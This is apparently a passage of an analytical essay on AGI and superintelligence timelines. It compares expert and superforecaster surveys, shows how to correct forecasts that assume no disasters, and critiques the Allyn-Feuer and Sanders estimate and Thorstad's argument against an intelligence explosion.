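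Other forecasts have also moved earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

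Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic said in a recent securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that meeting this threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause of the speedup. She thinks Anthropic has already met it.

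A broader panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public expect AGI to arrive. The experts' median was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This is an easier target than surpassing top experts at virtually everything, so the definition can't explain why the panel's date is so late.

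The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report. Its members may also be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is some reason to expect AGI before 2050, but forecasters who underestimated 18 months of progress could still be right about the next 24 years, particularly if the last steps are the hardest.

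Some predictions are too vague to compare with the others. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction a year later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds a subtler problem in the definition used by the forecasting site Metaculus. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, but an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

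### Forecasts that leave out disasters

The best-known surveys of AI researchers told respondents to ignore disasters. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major negative disruption, and to estimate when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070.

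Katja Grace and colleagues used the same assumption in 2016, when they asked several hundred machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50 percent chance of this was around 2060. When they repeated the survey in 2023, the median was 2047.

These dates now matter mainly as history. They are conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated assumption is true, though people still quote them as plain predictions. A researcher who was certain that a nuclear war would destroy every laboratory in 2030 could still have answered "2050" in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The surveys are therefore no evidence that superintelligence will come before a catastrophe.

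Several recent forecasts also depend on an assumption, usually a different one. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not been clear about this. Its documentation implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming none. Its forecasts now apply only if AI advances as fast as technically feasible, which excludes bans and, taken literally, wars. The November update assumes only that there is no substantial *deliberate* slowdown, which excludes a ban but not a blockade of Taiwan. Mowshowitz makes a similar exception for 2028 and expects longer timelines if companies or governments act together to limit progress.

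The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered what might block AGI, which suggests its members had obstacles in mind when they chose their dates. Metaculus forecasters predict when a system will be announced, so if a war delayed the announcement, the correct date would be later.

Removing the assumption of no disruption from a forecast takes two more estimates. Let *p* be the chance of success by some date without disruption, *d* the chance of a disruption before then, and *q* the chance of success despite it. The unconditional chance is

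(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *q*.

If a survey gives a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2050 (*p*), the chance of a disruption is 10 percent (*d*), and the chance of success despite one is 10 percent (*q*), the corrected forecast is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46 percent. The correction, *d* × (*p* − *q*), is largest when the original forecast is high and its date is far off. The table keeps *q* at 10 percent and uses made-up values for *d*.

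| Forecast without disruption | Chance of disruption by then | Forecast with disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by the end of 2027 | 2% | 49% |
| 50% by 2050 | 10% | 46% |
| 90% by 2070 | 20% | 74% |

Leaving disasters out of a forecast hardly matters for a date as near as 2027, but omitting deliberate slowdowns could matter much more, because governments could agree on a slowdown within months. If there were a 20 percent chance of an effective halt, and a halt cut the chance of success by the end of 2027 from 50 to 5 percent, the forecast would fall to 41 percent.

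The formula's accuracy depends on *d*, which has to be the chance of disruption in a world where AI would otherwise have succeeded. If rapid progress provokes wars, that chance is higher than the overall chance of disruption.

### An estimate that includes disasters

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* explicitly includes disasters in its forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it in 2023 for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges gave AGI a chance of between about 10 and 45 percent by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

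| Needed by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Far more chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
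| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| *All ten* | *0.4%* |

The forecast multiplies a 40 percent chance of a severe war by a 75 percent chance that such a war delays AI past 2042, which gives a 30 percent chance that war derails AI. It assumes that a severe enough depression happens about once in 200 years and has an even chance of causing the same delay. Multiplying the chances of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depression gives 60 percent, so the chance that a disaster derails AI is about 40 percent.

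The other two social obstacles are closer to Chalmers' motivational defeaters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to intervene when people see that computers can think and talk, and start to fear for their jobs. They also suggest that a superintelligent but expensive AI might advise people to slow down. That delay could not be a defeater, because superintelligence would already exist. Including these two obstacles raises the chance of some derailment to 62 percent.

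The paper's final figure is so low mainly because of the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to 1.1 percent. The three kinds of disaster reduce that only to about 0.6 percent, so the paper gives limited support to the claim that war will stop AI.

The definition of success is also very demanding. *Transformative AGI* must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and people must already be using it on a large scale. An AI far more intelligent than any human would not qualify if it cost more than human workers or had no robots to do physical work. The estimate could therefore be correct even if the chance of superintelligence by 2043 is much higher.

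Their 40 percent estimate is far above published estimates of catastrophic risk because it includes any disaster that delays AI past 2043. It works out to about 2.5 percent a year over twenty years, roughly thirty times the 0.07 to 0.09 percent a year implied by the usual estimates when AI risk is excluded. Most such disasters would not be defeaters on Chalmers' time scale.

### Multiplication, conditioning and Taiwan

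Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost inevitably give a low answer. Even if each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 percent. The multiplication is valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They say that their steps are general enough to cover different kinds of AI, and that they did adjust for earlier successes. For example, they assume that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today.

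The adjustment is harder for disasters. A world that has cheap AI, plenty of robots and a vastly larger chip industry by 2043 has probably avoided a ruinous war over Taiwan. If the estimated chance of building enough chips already accounts for the risk of such a war, multiplying it by the chance of avoiding the war counts that risk twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that one could order the steps differently, but they don't work out what difference that would make.

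They could reply that AI progress also makes war and regulation more likely, so the conditional risks should be higher. That is fair, and it might outweigh the double counting. But in many of the worlds where all the technical steps succeed by 2043, they succeed by 2035, which leaves eight fewer years for something to go wrong.

Taiwan has the largest effect on the estimate for war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that China has openly said it intends to take the island and is preparing its forces. They add that even without a wider war, the sanctions after an invasion would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. Military readiness is weaker evidence of an invasion than it seems, because a government may want the option without using it. The length of the delay is even more doubtful. If replacing Taiwan's factories takes three to seven years, a war in 2028 would delay chipmaking until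 2035 at the latest. That would push AI past 2042 only if AI had been due in the late 2030s anyway, or if the war did much more damage than the loss of the factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise lowering the chances of derailment if AI is only five to ten years away. At a constant 2.5 percent a year, their 40 percent chance of disaster would fall to 23 percent over ten years and 12 percent over five. These figures are for catastrophes that would delay AI, not block it.

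### What has happened to the technical steps

The technical steps look much more likely now than in 2023. Algorithms have come further than many people expected. Todd had expected four sources of progress to last until 2028, and all four have kept working so far. They include *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it learns from rewards for success.

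Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI would have difficulty learning quickly because people acquire many skills over years of trial and error. Models have overcome much of this difficulty in subjects such as programming, where a computer can check many attempts at once. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results in which a model matched human experts at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Skills without quick feedback, such as managing people, may still be hard for models to learn.

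They thought low running costs were the least likely step. They used the human brain to estimate how much computing AGI would need, and judged computers to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. Models have since taken over a substantial share of AI research, even though their hardware is still far less efficient than a brain by this measure. That suggests the brain is a poor guide to how much computing desk work requires, but it does not prove that AI could do every job for $25 an hour. Robots remain the step with the least progress.

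If all five technical steps were certain, the estimates for derailment would leave a 38 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Disasters and regulation made little difference to the original forecast because the technical steps had already reduced the chance to about 1 percent. Disasters and regulation matter more as those steps become more likely.

### Neither catastrophe nor superintelligence

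Superintelligence could also fail to arrive even if no catastrophe occurs. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for a long period.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because the labour and money put into research increased enormously.

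Rapid growth can also stop. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth and predicted an infinite world population in 2026. Extrapolating from past trends is therefore not enough to show that AI will keep accelerating.

This objection is stronger against an explosion within months than against Chalmers, who allows decades for each of the later stages. By Thorstad's own calculation, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, and even at 2 percent a year it would grow that much in about 350 years.

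Returns can diminish a good deal before they rule out Chalmers' conclusion. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes one year, and superintelligence takes ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. If AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes two thirds as long as the last, all ten take less than three years. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds effort, so that each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, all ten take 113 years, which is too slow to call an explosion but still within centuries. If each doubling takes twice as long as the last, all ten take 1,023 years, which is too long for Chalmers' conclusion to hold.

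The doubled pace of progress at Anthropic counts against strong diminishing returns in the near future, but it is weak evidence about the tenth doubling. According to Lorica, METR's estimate also falls from a factor of 2 to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

More computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more computers. If the added computers account for much of the acceleration, the case resembles Thorstad's example of computer chips, in which growing inputs hid falling productivity. No company can increase its spending on computers at that rate forever.

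Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's staff as much as they believe. In informal polls, they reported working twelve times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But they were comparing the newest AI with an older model, not with no AI, so 1.3 understates the full effect. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is probably higher.

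His other objection is to the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything. Progress in other fields may need data that researchers can collect only slowly, and METR's report covers only AI research. If AI could improve itself only at AI research, that would be one of Chalmers' correlation obstacles.

If superintelligence fails to arrive for any of these reasons, a later catastrophe would not be what prevented it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some structural obstacle rules out superintelligence before 2310, and that otherwise it is twenty years away. With a 0.08 percent annual hazard of a blocking catastrophe, the possible outcomes are:

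| Outcome by 2310 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 79% |
| A catastrophe prevents it | 1% |
| A structural obstacle prevents it, and there is also a catastrophe | 4% |
| A structural obstacle prevents it, without a catastrophe | 16% |

The 20 percent is only an assumption. Doubling it would leave fewer scenarios in which a catastrophe could prevent superintelligence, so it would not make catastrophe a more likely cause of failure. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist may therefore have no reason to expect a disaster.
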